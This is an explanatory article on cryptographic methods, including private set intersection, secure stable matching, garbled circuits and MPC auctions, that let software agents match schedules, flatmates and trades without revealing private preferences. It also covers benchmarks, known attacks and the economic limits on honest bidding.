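| Method | 65,536 items each | 1,048,576 items each | 16,777,216 items each |
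|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer (KKRT, 2016) | 0.14 s, 6.9 MB | 2.6 s, 114 MB | 48 s, 1,893 MB |
| VOLE | 0.04 s, 2.3 MB | 1.03 s, 32 MB | 22.1 s, 491 MB |
| Ling and colleagues | 0.02 s, 1.9 MB | 0.74 s, 30 MB | 14.4 s, 491 MB |

Over a slow 10-megabit connection, VOLE and the new design both need about 26 seconds for a million items, because sending the data takes most of the time. Protecting the new design against malicious parties raises its time for a million items only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76 seconds, and its data from 30 to 36 megabytes.

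This speed doesn't help with lists as short as a calendar's. VOLE's setup alone sends about 0.6 megabytes regardless of list length, 16 times as much as the whole classic protocol sends for 512 items. Rosulek and Trieu found that protocols based on oblivious transfer became faster than theirs only somewhere between 500 and 1,000 items on a fast network, and at larger sizes on a slow one.

### Learning a count, a sum or a single hour

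Sometimes even the list of shared items reveals too much. Two strangers' agents might want to know how many contacts their principals share before either names one. Facebook's *Private matching for compute*, a post from July 2020, describes a small change to the Diffie-Hellman protocol that lets the agents count matches without identifying them. Each side shuffles the other's numbers before returning them. In the calendar example, Ana's agent might get back 6 and 3 instead of 3 and 6. It would still see one match but could not tell whether it was Monday or Tuesday.

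*Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality*, by Miao, Patel and colleagues, defines a variant that also reveals a total. One party attaches a number to each of its items, and the protocol returns how many items match and the sum of their numbers. A shop that knows what each customer spent and an advertiser that knows who saw an advertisement could use this to learn the total spending of customers who saw it, without learning which people appear in both sets of records.

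Two agents scheduling a meeting need to learn only one hour when both people are free. Circuit PSI can find one without showing either agent the full set of matches. For each position in the list, each agent receives a random-looking bit. The two bits differ if there is a match and are equal if there isn't, so neither agent can tell which from its own bit alone. The agents then feed their bits into a small MPC calculation that returns only, say, the earliest match.

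This hides more but takes more computation and communication. For a million items, Ling and colleagues' version needed 4.6 seconds and 105 megabytes before the final calculation. It is also secure only against semi-honest parties, and the one malicious-secure version they know of runs nearly 20 times slower than an earlier semi-honest one. But with only 360 slots, the agents could skip PSI and use general MPC to compare the calendars slot by slot, which would also hide how many free hours each person has.

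Group meetings need a different protocol. If five friends ran PSI in pairs, Ana's agent would learn which hours she shares with each friend, though it needs only the hours that suit everyone. Multi-party PSI returns just those. In *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026), ten parties with a million items each finished in 8.8 seconds and exchanged 1,140 megabytes. The design tolerates eight malicious parties out of ten, provided that two designated parties do not work together.

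### Items that almost match

PSI finds only exact matches. If Ana's agent writes "14:00" and Ben's writes "2 pm", the hashes won't match, so the agents must first agree on a format. A shared format doesn't help when values are similar but not equal, as when two people looking for a flat to share want slightly different rents, sizes and distances from the centre.

Fuzzy PSI returns items that lie within a chosen distance of each other. One agent could list every acceptable variant of each item, but with eight measurements per item and a tolerance of 16 units either way, each item would have 33⁸ variants, about 1.4 trillion. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) checks each measurement separately, so the agent needs only 8 × 33 = 264 values per item. The protocol first labels the items so that any two close ones get the same label,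 then checks the exact distance only between items with equal labels. For large tolerances, it shortens the lists further with binary prefixes. For instance, the numbers from 32 to 63 all start with 1 when written with six binary digits, so a single entry can stand for all 32.

The protocol still takes far more time and data than exact matching. For 65,536 items on each side, with eight measurements and a tolerance of 16, it took 25 seconds and 1,738 megabytes on a powerful server. Ling and colleagues' exact PSI handled the same number of items in 0.02 seconds and 1.9 megabytes on a laptop. Short lists are still practical, with 256 items and four measurements taking 0.3 seconds and 7.3 megabytes.

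The protocol also requires every item to differ from all the others on the same list by more than twice the tolerance in at least one measurement. Flats usually differ enough, but free hours may not. If the tolerance is half an hour, Ana's agent could not list both 14:00 and 14:30.

Fuzzy PSI is also less mature than exact PSI. In *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) say the field is at an early stage. They also found that a protocol published in 2025 leaks the sender's data because it uses the same random mask for several values. Yang and colleagues had benchmarked their own protocol against that one.

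### Who uses PSI today

Google has deployed a variant of PSI that reveals a count and a sum. According to Rosulek and Trieu, its engineers chose the slower Diffie-Hellman method because the work involved several businesses whose servers were far apart, and adding processors cost much less than adding network capacity. Couteau and Bui's *Private set intersection (PSI) from pseudorandom correlation generator (PCG)* lists Google's Password Checkup, contact tracing and measuring advertising among PSI's uses. A password check compares a user's passwords with a list of leaked ones without showing the passwords to the company or the list to the user.

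The evidence that Meta uses private matching in its products is weaker. In 2020 the company, then called Facebook, released the code for two matching protocols. One of them, Private-ID, matched 100 million records in an hour. But the company said much work remained before any of its products could use the protocols.

Contact discovery, in which an app checks which of a user's contacts already have accounts, is harder because the lists are very different in size. Ling and colleagues tested a list of 1,024 items against one of 16.8 million. Their protocol finished in 1.3 seconds on a fast network but sent 256 megabytes, too much for a phone to download at every check. An older method based on homomorphic encryption took 5.8 seconds and sent only 4 megabytes, not counting a one-time preparation. Signal moved its lookup into a TEE instead.

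### List sizes and false lists

A standard PSI run reveals the length of each list, so Ana's agent learns how many free hours Ben has. Ben's agent could hide this by adding random entries that match nothing until the list reaches a fixed length. But if every honest list has 360 entries, neither agent can tell an honest list from one that names every slot in the month.

Entering such a list is itself an attack, and protocols secure against malicious parties do not prevent it. If Ana's agent enters all 360 slots, it needs less than half a second to learn every hour that Ben is free.

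A similar attack worked on WhatsApp, which lets users look up phone numbers from their address books. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), researchers from the University of Vienna and SBA Research report using open-source WhatsApp clients to submit candidate numbers. They tested 7,000 numbers per second in each session and confirmed 3.5 billion accounts, and WhatsApp did not block their accounts or internet address. Meta has since mitigated the problem. The lookup did not use PSI, but PSI would not have prevented the attack, because the service would still have answered dishonest users' queries.

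Ben's agent could refuse any list longer than, say, 40 hours. Ana's agent could then use a false list to learn about at most 40 slots per run, though it could try others later. The limit is only approximate in newer protocols, which compress the list so that the other side cannot count its entries exactly. When a party declares 1,024 items, Rosulek and Trieu's proof rules out only lists of about 8,200 or more, though they suspect that cheating on anything near this scale is infeasible in practice.

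Ethereum also recommends a minimum list size, because a list with a single entry turns the protocol into a yes-or-no test, such as whether Ben is free at the time of a particular support group. An agent can easily get around this rule by filling the rest of the list with hours that don't exist.

Checking the inputs works better when someone can confirm they are genuine. Bluesky makes users prove they own their phone number before any matching starts, and it matches two people only if both have opted in and each has the other's number. An attacker therefore cannot find a stranger by uploading random numbers.

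Nobody can vouch for Ana's free hours in the same way, so Ben's best protection is to limit what the computation reveals. If the agents compute one shared hour, chosen at random, an agent that claims to be free all month learns only one hour when Ben is free.

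## How can many people be matched when no one may see all their preferences?

PSI works when the answer depends on only two lists, but matching flatmates depends on the rankings of all sixty people. Suppose thirty of them have a spare room, thirty need one, and each person ranks everyone on the other side. A good result is a stable matching, in which no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. If a matching is unstable, such a pair could leave their partners and move in together.

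In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that two equally large groups always have a stable matching, and they gave an algorithm that finds one. The guarantee holds only when each pair takes one person from each group. If any of the sixty people could live with any other, there might be no stable matching.

### The Gale-Shapley algorithm

Take three people who need a room (Ben, Carla and Dev) and three who have one (Ana, Emil and Fatima).

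| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ana | Emil | Fatima |
| Carla | Ana | Fatima | Emil |
| Dev | Emil | Ana | Fatima |
| Ana | Dev | Carla | Ben |
| Emil | Ben | Dev | Carla |
| Fatima | Ben | Carla | Dev |

The room-seekers propose to hosts, each starting at the top of their list. Each host keeps the best proposal so far but can drop it for a better one.

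1. Ben proposes to Ana, who keeps him for now.
2. Carla proposes to Ana, who prefers her and drops Ben.
3. Ben proposes to Emil, who keeps him.
4. Dev proposes to Emil, who prefers Ben and refuses.
5. Dev proposes to Ana, who prefers him and drops Carla.
6. Carla proposes to Fatima, who keeps her.

Everyone now has a partner. Carla would rather live with Ana, but Ana prefers Dev, so the two have no reason to break away together. The same holds for every other pair.

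With *n* people on each side, the algorithm needs at most *n*² − *n* + 1 proposals, or seven in this example. It gives every proposer the best partner they could have in any stable matching, so it matters which side proposes. The US residency match, which assigns medical graduates to hospitals, originally favoured the hospitals. Its organisers later commissioned an algorithm that favours applicants, as Doerner, Evans and shelat recount in *Secure Stable Matching at Scale* (2016).

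The agents could run these steps by messaging each other directly, but every proposal reveals a preference. In the first round, people propose only to their first choices, so Ana's agent would learn that both Ben and Carla rank her first. According to *Privacy Attacks on Stable Marriage* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Figiel and colleagues, 2026), hosts who refuse every proposal learn each seeker's complete ranking, and repeated matchings can expose preferences even when the steps stay hidden.

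Secrecy also discourages lying. When seekers propose, they gain nothing by misreporting their rankings, but a host who knows everyone's rankings can sometimes get a better partner by falsely calling some seekers unacceptable. Mondal, Panda and colleagues point out in *Fast and Secure Oblivious Stable Matching over Arithmetic Circuits* (2023) that a host who can't see the other rankings can't predict whether such a lie will help or backfire.

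### Calculating with split numbers

MPC can run the algorithm without showing anyone the rankings. One method, secret sharing, splits each number into random-looking pieces and gives each piece to a different server. The example below uses two servers and, as before, keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

Consider step 5, where Dev proposes to Ana while she is holding on to Carla. Carla's number is 5 and Dev's is 8. A secret switch *s* is 1 if Ana prefers the newcomer and 0 if she doesn't. Ana's new match is then

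*s* × (8 − 5) + 5

which gives 8 for Dev if *s* is 1 and 5 for Carla if *s* is 0. Mondal and colleagues use this formula in place of an ordinary "if", which would show the servers which way the decision went.

To share Carla's 5, her agent picks a random number, 20, for Server 1 and sends 8 to Server 2, because 20 + 8 = 28, which leaves 5 when divided by 23. Either piece alone could belong to any number. The servers also need two random numbers, *p* and *q*, and their product. They prepare all three in advance, and each server holds only one piece of each.

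| Secret | Value | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| Dev | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| Switch *s* | 1 | 17 | 7 |
| *p* | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| *q* | 7 | 19 | 11 |
| *p* × *q* | 14 | 11 | 3 |

1. Each server subtracts its piece of Carla from its piece of Dev. Server 1 gets 14 and Server 2 gets 12, which together leave 3, the difference between 8 and 5. Neither server has sent anything.
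2. To multiply the switch by this difference, the servers first disguise both numbers. Each subtracts its piece of *p* from its piece of the switch, and its piece of *q* from its piece of the difference. They exchange the results and learn *u* = 22 and *v* = 19. Because *p* and *q* are random, *u* and *v* reveal nothing about the switch or the difference.
3. Each server adds up *u* times its piece of *q*, *v* times its piece of *p*, and its piece of *p* × *q*. Server 1 also adds *u* × *v*. Server 1 ends with 6 and Server 2 with 20, which together leave 3, the correct product of 1 and 3.
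4. Each server adds its piece of Carla. Server 1 now has 3 and Server 2 has 5, which add up to 8, Dev's number.

Step 3 works because the switch equals *u* + *p*, the difference equals *v* + *q*, and (*u* + *p*)(*v* + *q*) = *uv* + *uq* + *vp* + *pq*. Neither server can tell whether Ana's match has changed. If the switch had been 0, the same steps would have produced new pieces of Carla's 5. The servers get their pieces of the switch by comparing Ana's rankings of Carla and Dev, which takes many more multiplications of this kind.

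Addition takes almost no work, but each multiplication uses up numbers prepared in advance and requires the servers to exchange messages. Preparing those numbers can be most of the work. In 2014, Marcel Keller and Peter Scholl matched 128 pairs in about two and a half hours, but the preparation would have taken an estimated 1,000 processor-days.

The fastest matching programs for two servers use a related method called garbled circuits. Each user splits every bit of a ranking between the servers. One server then writes the calculation as a series of small encrypted tables, and the other decrypts one entry in each table without learning what it stands for. Each table takes about 32 bytes, and the servers can process roughly three million tables a second.

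### Hiding whose turn it is

Encrypting the rankings is not enough, because the servers could learn a lot from which entries they read. If they fetched Carla's first choice, then later her second, and stopped there, they would know that she was matched with her second choice. Once they saw that her match was Fatima, they would know that Fatima was her second choice.

The simplest remedy is to read every entry for each proposal, which hides the one that is needed. With 512 pairs, the seekers' lists have 262,144 entries, and the worst case takes almost as many proposals, so the servers would read about 69 billion entries. An ordinary program would read one entry per proposal.

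A remedy that takes less work is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which keeps shuffling stored data so that the positions a program reads reveal nothing. Each read still takes far more work than an ordinary one. Doerner and colleagues noticed that Gale-Shapley doesn't need everything ORAM provides, because the algorithm reads each seeker's list only once, from top to bottom. They therefore shuffle all the lists together once and attach to each entry the encrypted position of the next entry on the same list. When the servers follow one of these pointers, they see only a random position that they have not visited before.

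The number of reads must also stay secret, because it equals the sum of the ranks the seekers gave their final partners. In the example, six proposals mean that the three seekers got their second choices on average. Doerner and colleagues' program therefore always makes the maximum number of reads, reading dummy entries once everyone has a partner.

*Toward Practical Secure Stable Matching* (Riazi, Songhori and colleagues, 2017) offers the option of stopping as soon as everyone has a partner. The servers then learn the number of proposals but nothing else. When rankings are random, this number grows only slightly faster than the number of pairs, so stopping early saves most of the work. The number reveals most in extreme cases. For example, if 512 seekers need only 512 proposals, each got their first choice.

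### What private matching costs

Philippe Golle published the first private stable-matching protocol in 2006. Several "matching authorities" would have run it on encrypted rankings, and it guaranteed privacy if most of the authorities were honest. Nobody built it, and Matthew Franklin and colleagues soon showed that it would fail in some cases. They also showed that the number of slow public-key operations it needed grew with the fifth power of the number of pairs, reaching around 35 trillion for 512 pairs. Later teams built working versions for small markets, one of which needed over eight minutes to match four pairs. By early 2016, the best program took 33 hours to match 512 pairs.

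| Protocol | Pairs | Time | Data sent between servers | Servers that must not collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golle (2006) | Never built | – | – | Most of the authorities must be honest |
| Doerner and colleagues | 512 | 48 minutes | About 300 GB | 2 |
| Doerner and colleagues | 1,024 | 3.8 hours | About 1.4 TB | 2 |
| Riazi and colleagues, full run | 512 | 7.9 hours | 3.8 TB | 2 |
| Riazi and colleagues, stopping early | 512 | 4.6 minutes | 37 GB | 2 |
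| Riazi and colleagues, stopping early | About 8,000 | 1.25 days (estimate) | 14.5 TB | 2 |

Doerner and colleagues counted encrypted tables but didn't measure data, so the data figures given here for their work are estimates that assume 32 bytes per table. By the same arithmetic, the search with thirty people on each side would take about 20 seconds and 2 GB of data, which is practical for something people do once.

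They also simulated the 2016 US residency match, with 35,476 applicants and 4,836 programmes. It took 18.2 hours and cost less than $16 in rented computing. This was feasible because each applicant could rank at most 15 programmes, which cut the lists from a possible 172 million entries to about 532,000. The simulation used random rankings and left out couples who want to be placed together. Matching couples sometimes requires going back up a list, but the method depends on never reading an entry twice.

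The newest of these protocols, by Mondal and colleagues, dates from November 2023. It works with any number of servers and uses a more efficient way to look up an entry at a secret position. They tested it with different numbers of servers, network delays and kinds of attacker. Other researchers are working on making hidden memory access more efficient in general. *Ramen* (2023), for instance, gives a three-server method that stays private if one server is semi-honest.

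### Who runs the servers?

Ana's and Ben's agents run PSI themselves, so they don't need to trust a third party. In the two-server matching protocols, all sixty people send pieces of their rankings to two servers, which calculate the result. Neither server can read a ranking alone, but together they could reconstruct all of them without anyone else noticing. No single company sees everything, but participants have to rely on two organisations' promise not to combine the pieces they hold.

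The protection depends on who runs the two servers. A listings website and a tenants' association have different interests, and each would lose something if the other cheated. Two companies with the same owner would offer little protection. Doerner and colleagues also assume that both servers follow the protocol, and they suggest that professional bodies and government agencies may deserve that much trust.

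Having independent organisations run the two servers could also slow the matching, because their machines would probably be further apart. Doerner and colleagues ran both servers in one Amazon data centre, where a message took about 0.15 milliseconds. With 512 pairs, the servers have to exchange at least one message for each of 262,144 reads, so a delay of 50 milliseconds per message would add more than three and a half hours.

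The participants could also act as the servers. In some MPC protocols, including the one Mondal and colleagues built on, Ana's data stays private even if everyone else colludes. However, each additional participant adds communication, and all sixty agents would have to stay online until the end.

### Matching buyers with sellers

Financial markets have the same problem on a larger scale. A dark pool is a trading venue that hides orders from the public until they trade, but its operator normally sees them all. Some operators have abused this access. According to US regulators, a secret trading desk at the broker ITG used live feeds of customers' orders. If listings like Ana's included reservation prices, they would contain much the same information as these orders, and the operator of a marketplace that matched thousands of bicycles would be in the same position.

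*SoK*, an October 2026 survey by Arote, Saiz and Kiffer, compares 22 designs that aim to prevent this, 13 for financial instruments and 9 for assets on blockchains. Fourteen use MPC, usually among servers that must not collude. Others use homomorphic encryption, so that an operator can match orders it cannot read, but someone still has to hold the key that decrypts the result. Tristero runs the matching inside a TEE, so it depends on the hardware. Differential privacy adds noise or dummy orders to limit what the result reveals about any one order. It guarantees that changing a single order alters the probability of any outcome by at most a set factor, apart from a small allowance. Indiff-Priv matches orders this way, but its users still have to trust a central operator. Arote and colleagues conclude that these methods change whom or what users must trust but don't remove the need for trust.

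The survey lists three designs whose matching relies on cryptographic assumptions alone: FutureMEX, Renegade and PrivacyDP. FutureMEX and Renegade can do this because each party to the calculation supplies its own order, but both still expose order details. FutureMEX broadcasts the price and quantity of every order and hides only who placed it. Renegade traders use a relayer, a service that finds counterparties and runs the matching, and the relayer sees the whole order. In a separate 2026 paper, the same three researchers and a colleague found that Renegade does not meet some of its privacy claims.

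Other designs use cryptography for only part of the job:

- In CryptSec and BlockAuction, the operator decrypts the orders and matches them in the open. The cryptography only lets others check the result.
- In Deep Ocean, the operator sees what each trader wants to exchange and at what price. Only the comparison of order sizes is private.
- Rialto sorts orders by price under MPC, but the sorted list then reveals which orders had the better prices.

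Every design except KickBucket reveals that an order exists. KickBucket hides real orders among dummy ones. After matching, 15 of the 22 designs reveal at least part of the result unencrypted, and 8 of the 12 that specify how payment works make some payment details public. The survey is based on each design's own documents, so the real protection may be weaker.

### Matching people by rating

Some services don't need rankings. They give each user a score and pair people whose scores are close, as online games do and as the dating app Tinder once did. Budzys, Liu and Michalas (2026), in *Hidden Elo*, designed a way to do this without showing the service the scores. It uses the Elo system from chess, which works out a new rating as

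new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

where the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)) and *K* sets how fast ratings move. If Ben has a rating of 1500 and plays someone rated 1700, his expected score is 0.24. If he wins and *K* is 20, he gains about 15 points.

In Hidden Elo, the service stores the ratings encrypted and updates them with homomorphic encryption. A separate "key curator" decrypts each new rating and tells it to the player. The player then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the rating falls within a band, such as 1400 to 1600, and the service pairs players in the same band.

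The encrypted ratings stayed accurate over 10,000 consecutive updates, differing from the ordinary calculation by 0.00056 points on average and never by more than 0.0035. But a single update covering three games took 23.25 seconds at the standard 128-bit security level, compared with a fraction of a second without encryption. Refreshing the encrypted data took about 16 of those seconds. This step is needed because each operation adds noise that would eventually ruin the result, and it requires a key of about 7.5 GB. The service can process earlier games in advance, which cuts the player's wait to about 18 seconds. Budzys and colleagues did not time the zero-knowledge proof, so the total time would be longer.

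The key curator in Hidden Elo still sees every rating, which is the information the system was designed to hide. Budzys and colleagues suggest running the curator inside a TEE. The service also knows more than each player's band. It assigns each player's starting rating, which the player then shifts by a secret random amount, and it knows the result of every game. It could use the Elo formula to roughly estimate everyone's rating.

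### Use in real markets

According to Arote and colleagues, a sealed-bid auction was one of the first practical uses of MPC. The evidence for private stable matching comes from experiments and simulations. The US residency match still collects everyone's rankings and pairs people centrally, although Doerner and colleagues argued in 2016 that a private version would be affordable. Ten years later, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues think the cost and feasibility of private methods in large markets still need more study.

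Kidney exchange is another candidate. Patients whose willing donors are incompatible swap donors, and the matching depends on medical records. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Approximation of the Kidney Exchange Problem* (2023) is one of several studies on running the exchange under MPC, and its tests were also simulations.

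## Can two agents agree on a price without revealing their limits?

In the bicycle sale, Ana will take no less than 60 and Ben will pay up to 100. Their agents first need to know whether Ben's limit is at least Ana's. Andrew Yao posed the same problem in 1982, using the example of two millionaires who want to learn which is richer without disclosing their wealth. One solution is the garbled circuit, which the fastest matching programs also use. The two agents can run one without any servers. Ana's agent encrypts the calculation, and Ben's carries it out without being able to read it.

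### Inside a garbled circuit

In binary, 60 is 0111100 and 100 is 1100100. A circuit compares them digit by digit, using small steps called gates. The first gate checks whether Ben's last digit is at least as large as Ana's, which is true unless Ana's is 1 and Ben's is 0.

Ana's agent replaces every digit and every answer with a random number called a label. For each possible pair of digits, it adds the two digits' labels to the label of the right answer and keeps the last three figures of the total.

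| Ana's digit (label) | Ben's digit (label) | Answer (label) | Encrypted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (412) | 0 (168) | Yes (824) | 404 |
| 0 (412) | 1 (590) | Yes (824) | 826 |
| 1 (735) | 0 (168) | No (307) | 210 |
| 1 (735) | 1 (590) | Yes (824) | 149 |

1. Ana's agent shuffles the four encrypted answers and sends them to Ben's agent. It also sends 412, the label for Ana's digit, which is 0. Ben's agent can't tell whether 412 stands for 0 or 1.
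2. Ben's digit is also 0, so his agent needs the label 168. It gets this label, and only this one, by oblivious transfer, which hides its choice from Ana's agent.
3. Ben's agent subtracts both labels from the matching encrypted answer. 404 − 412 − 168 gives −176, and adding 1,000 gives 824. The same subtraction turns the other three entries into meaningless numbers.

Ben's agent now holds 824 but doesn't know that it means yes. It uses this label as an input to the next step, which compares the next pair of digits. If those digits are equal, the answer stays the same. If they differ, the answer becomes yes if Ben has the 1 and no if Ana does. For 60 and 100, the answer changes to no at the fourth digit from the right and back to yes at the seventh. Ana's agent reveals what the labels mean only for this final answer.

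Real labels are about 39 digits long, and each carries a marker showing which entry to decrypt. Real systems also scramble the answers with a hash of the two labels, because plain addition would let Ben's agent work out the labels it was not given. Seven binary digits require seven tables, which take up about 224 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each, plus the oblivious transfers.

Ben's agent then sends the final label to Ana's agent, which looks up its meaning. Ben's agent cannot lie about the answer, because it would have to guess the other label. Ana's agent could cheat by encrypting a different calculation, such as one that returns Ben's first digit. To prevent this, Ben's agent can demand 40 encrypted copies, have Ana's agent open a random selection for inspection, and use the rest. Forty copies of the comparison take less than 9 kilobytes.

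With a few more gates, the circuit can return a price. It adds the two limits to get 160, which is 10100000 in binary, then halves it by dropping the last digit, which gives 1010000, or 80. Other gates blank out the price if Ben's limit is below Ana's. The whole calculation needs about 21 tables. Ben can still work out Ana's limit from the price and his own limit.

Agents can also use homomorphic encryption for the comparison. In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), the agents encrypt their limits with the Paillier scheme, which lets them add encrypted numbers, and compute only whether a deal is possible. This takes 120 milliseconds on a high-end device. If a deal is possible, they exchange offers until the offers almost meet, then split the remaining difference. The price doesn't directly reveal the limits, but each agent can learn something from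 the other's offers.

### Why would Ben enter his real limit?

These methods hide the numbers that the agents enter, but they don't give the agents a reason to enter true ones. Ben can pay less if his agent enters 70 instead of 100, and Ana can get more if her agent enters a number above her true minimum. If her agent enters 85 while Ben's enters 70, the circuit correctly outputs "no deal", and they lose a sale worth a combined 40 to them.

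Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer pricing rule can fully solve this problem. They considered one buyer and one seller who each know what the object is worth to them but know only the likely range of the other's value. The two values are independent, the ranges overlap, and any value within a range is possible. Under these conditions, no rule can meet all four of these requirements:

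- Neither side gains by misreporting its value if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The theorem covers haggling as well as sealed offers. A coordinator could reproduce the result of any way of bargaining by asking both sides for their true values and then playing their strategies for them, so it is enough to study rules under which people report honestly. This coordinator is the ideal trusted party that cryptographers try to imitate, so the theorem applies even to a perfect protocol.

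Under one rule that makes both sides honest, Ben pays whatever limit Ana reports, and Ana receives whatever limit Ben reports. Neither can get a better price by lying. But if Ana's limit is 60 and Ben's is 100, Ben pays 60 and Ana receives 100, so somebody else has to supply the missing 40.

### How much trade is lost

Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the case in which both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Let *v* be the buyer's value and *c* the seller's. The two name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone:

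- the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12
- the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4

The buyer's formula comes from weighing two effects. Under the seller's strategy, asks fall evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises a bid *b* slightly, he wins a few more sales, each worth *v* − *b* to him. But he also pays half of the increase in every sale he would have won anyway, which are those with asks between 1/4 and *b*. His best bid balances the two:

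*v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2

Solving for *b* gives 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The seller's formula follows in the same way.

On a scale from 0 to 100, Ben bids 75 and Ana asks 65, so they trade at 70. If Ben's limit were 80, he would bid about 62 and the sale would fail, even though it would have gained them 20 in total. In general, the bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's limit *v* exceeds the seller's limit *c* by at least 1/4 of the scale.

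The expected loss follows from the gap *d* = *v* − *c*. For gaps above zero, the probability density is 1 − *d*, because large gaps are rarer than small ones. If every worthwhile sale took place, the expected gain would be

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6

Counting only gaps of 1/4 or more, it is

∫_{1/4}¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 9/64

which is about 84% of the possible gain. The two sides miss 44% of worthwhile sales, but these are the ones worth least. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other way of bargaining does better in this case. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average, as much as all the sales are worth.

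They also considered a broker who controls the only channel between buyer and seller and wants to maximize profit. This broker arranges a sale only if the gap is at least 1/2, which halves the possible gain. Ana and Ben, whose gap is 0.4 on this scale, would not trade.

### Ways around the theorem

Some exceptions come from changing the assumptions about values. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale in that case, but would miss some if values in between were also possible. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that two people can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if how much money they have affects their choices enough. A buyer who is afraid of losing a house may bid close to his limit, but Ben probably doesn't feel that strongly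 about a second-hand bicycle.

More traders also help. According to the textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, one buyer and one seller is the worst case, and the loss per person shrinks towards zero as the market grows. With many rivals, each trader has little influence on the price and loses good deals by exaggerating.

When agents trade repeatedly, their reports can be judged together. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, cite earlier work by Jackson and Sonnenschein and by Fang and Norman that comes close to full efficiency by linking many independent decisions. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme, a trader must report high and low values about as often as they should occur. Over a hundred purchases, Ben's agent could not claim every time that he would pay very little. This suits companies that trade every day better than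 Ana, who has one bicycle to sell. Dealing repeatedly with the same person can also make people more secretive, because Ana would remember Ben's limit the next time he wanted to buy from her.

Reputation works less well when the limits stay encrypted, because nobody can see whether Ben's was honest. Other people could judge his agent only by what they can observe, such as how often it leaves without a deal. Ben's agent could prove that it runs published code that never alters the limit he gives it, but Ben could still give it a false limit of 70.

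Adding more issues to a negotiation sometimes helps. Figueroa and Skreta studied two people trading two assets, with payments in money. If Ana owns a bicycle frame and Ben owns the wheels that fit it, each asset is worth more with the other, and fully efficient trade can be possible. It is impossible if Ana owns both parts and Ben wants them. When the assets are substitutes, such as two similar bicycles, efficient trade can be possible if Ana owns both, but not if each person owns one. The result for substitutes partly depends on allowing the second bicycle to be a burden, for instance because Ana pays to store it.

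### Negotiating many issues under encryption

Comparing two limits takes only a tiny circuit, but searching through many possible agreements takes far more computation. Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025), in the proceedings *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems*, built a fully private version of such a search for groups of 2 to 17 agents. Each agent gives every issue a private score, and each issue uses up part of a shared budget. The program looks for the set of issues with the highest total score that fits within the budget. Flatmates might use this to choose which improvements to pay for.

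Each agent splits its scores between two mediators who must not work together. A third mediator starts the search with a random affordable agreement. The program then adds or removes one issue at a time and keeps the change if it raises the total score. A second version, called simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse agreement to avoid getting stuck on one that no single change can improve. An earlier protocol by Fujita, Ito and Klein hid the individual scores but showed each agreement it tried, which could reveal people's preferences. The new program reveals only the final agreement and its total score.

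This privacy takes a lot of time and data. With 17 agents and at most 100 search steps, the annealing version ran for 10,659 seconds, or almost three hours, and exchanged 2.3 terabytes. The older method ran for 677 seconds and exchanged 71 gigabytes. With 16 agents, generating secret random numbers took 70% of the measured time, proposing new agreements 11%, updating stored lists 8%, and adding up the scores about 5%. Two agents needed about a minute.

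Sakuma and colleagues ran everything on one laptop, so their times include no network delay. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a 50-megabit connection would take more than four days.

The program maximises the total of the scores without checking that they are true, so an agent that doubles all its scores pulls the result towards its own wishes. People also have to express their wishes as numbers, unless a language model acts as a go-between.

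### The Danish sugar-beet auction

A simpler calculation worked in a real market in 2008. Danish farmers held contracts to deliver sugar beets to Danisco, the country's only processor. After the EU cut its support for beet growing, the farmers needed a way to trade these contracts so that production moved to the most profitable farms. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes how they built an auction for this using MPC.

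The main difficulty was choosing an auctioneer. Bids reveal a farm's finances and productivity, and Danisco could have used them when it renegotiated contracts. But Danisco insisted on helping to run the auction, because some contracts served as security for farmers' debts to the company. A consultancy would have been expensive, so three parties shared the job: Danisco, the growers' association DKS, and the research project that developed the system. Each farmer's computer split the bid into encrypted pieces for the three parties' servers. Any two servers together could have read a bid, but none could alone.

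Each bid stated how much the farmer would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The servers added up supply and demand without decrypting individual bids, and looked for the price where the two matched. Supply rises with price and demand falls, so the servers could find that price in about 12 comparisons by starting in the middle and discarding half of the remaining prices each time. They could make the result of each comparison public, because anyone who knew the final price could work out those results anyway.

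On 14 January 2008, three ordinary laptops acting as the servers processed bids from 1,229 farmers. The calculation took about thirty minutes, according to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, and farmers traded contracts for around 25,000 tons. In test runs with 500 or more bidders, preparing the encrypted bids took longer than searching for the price.

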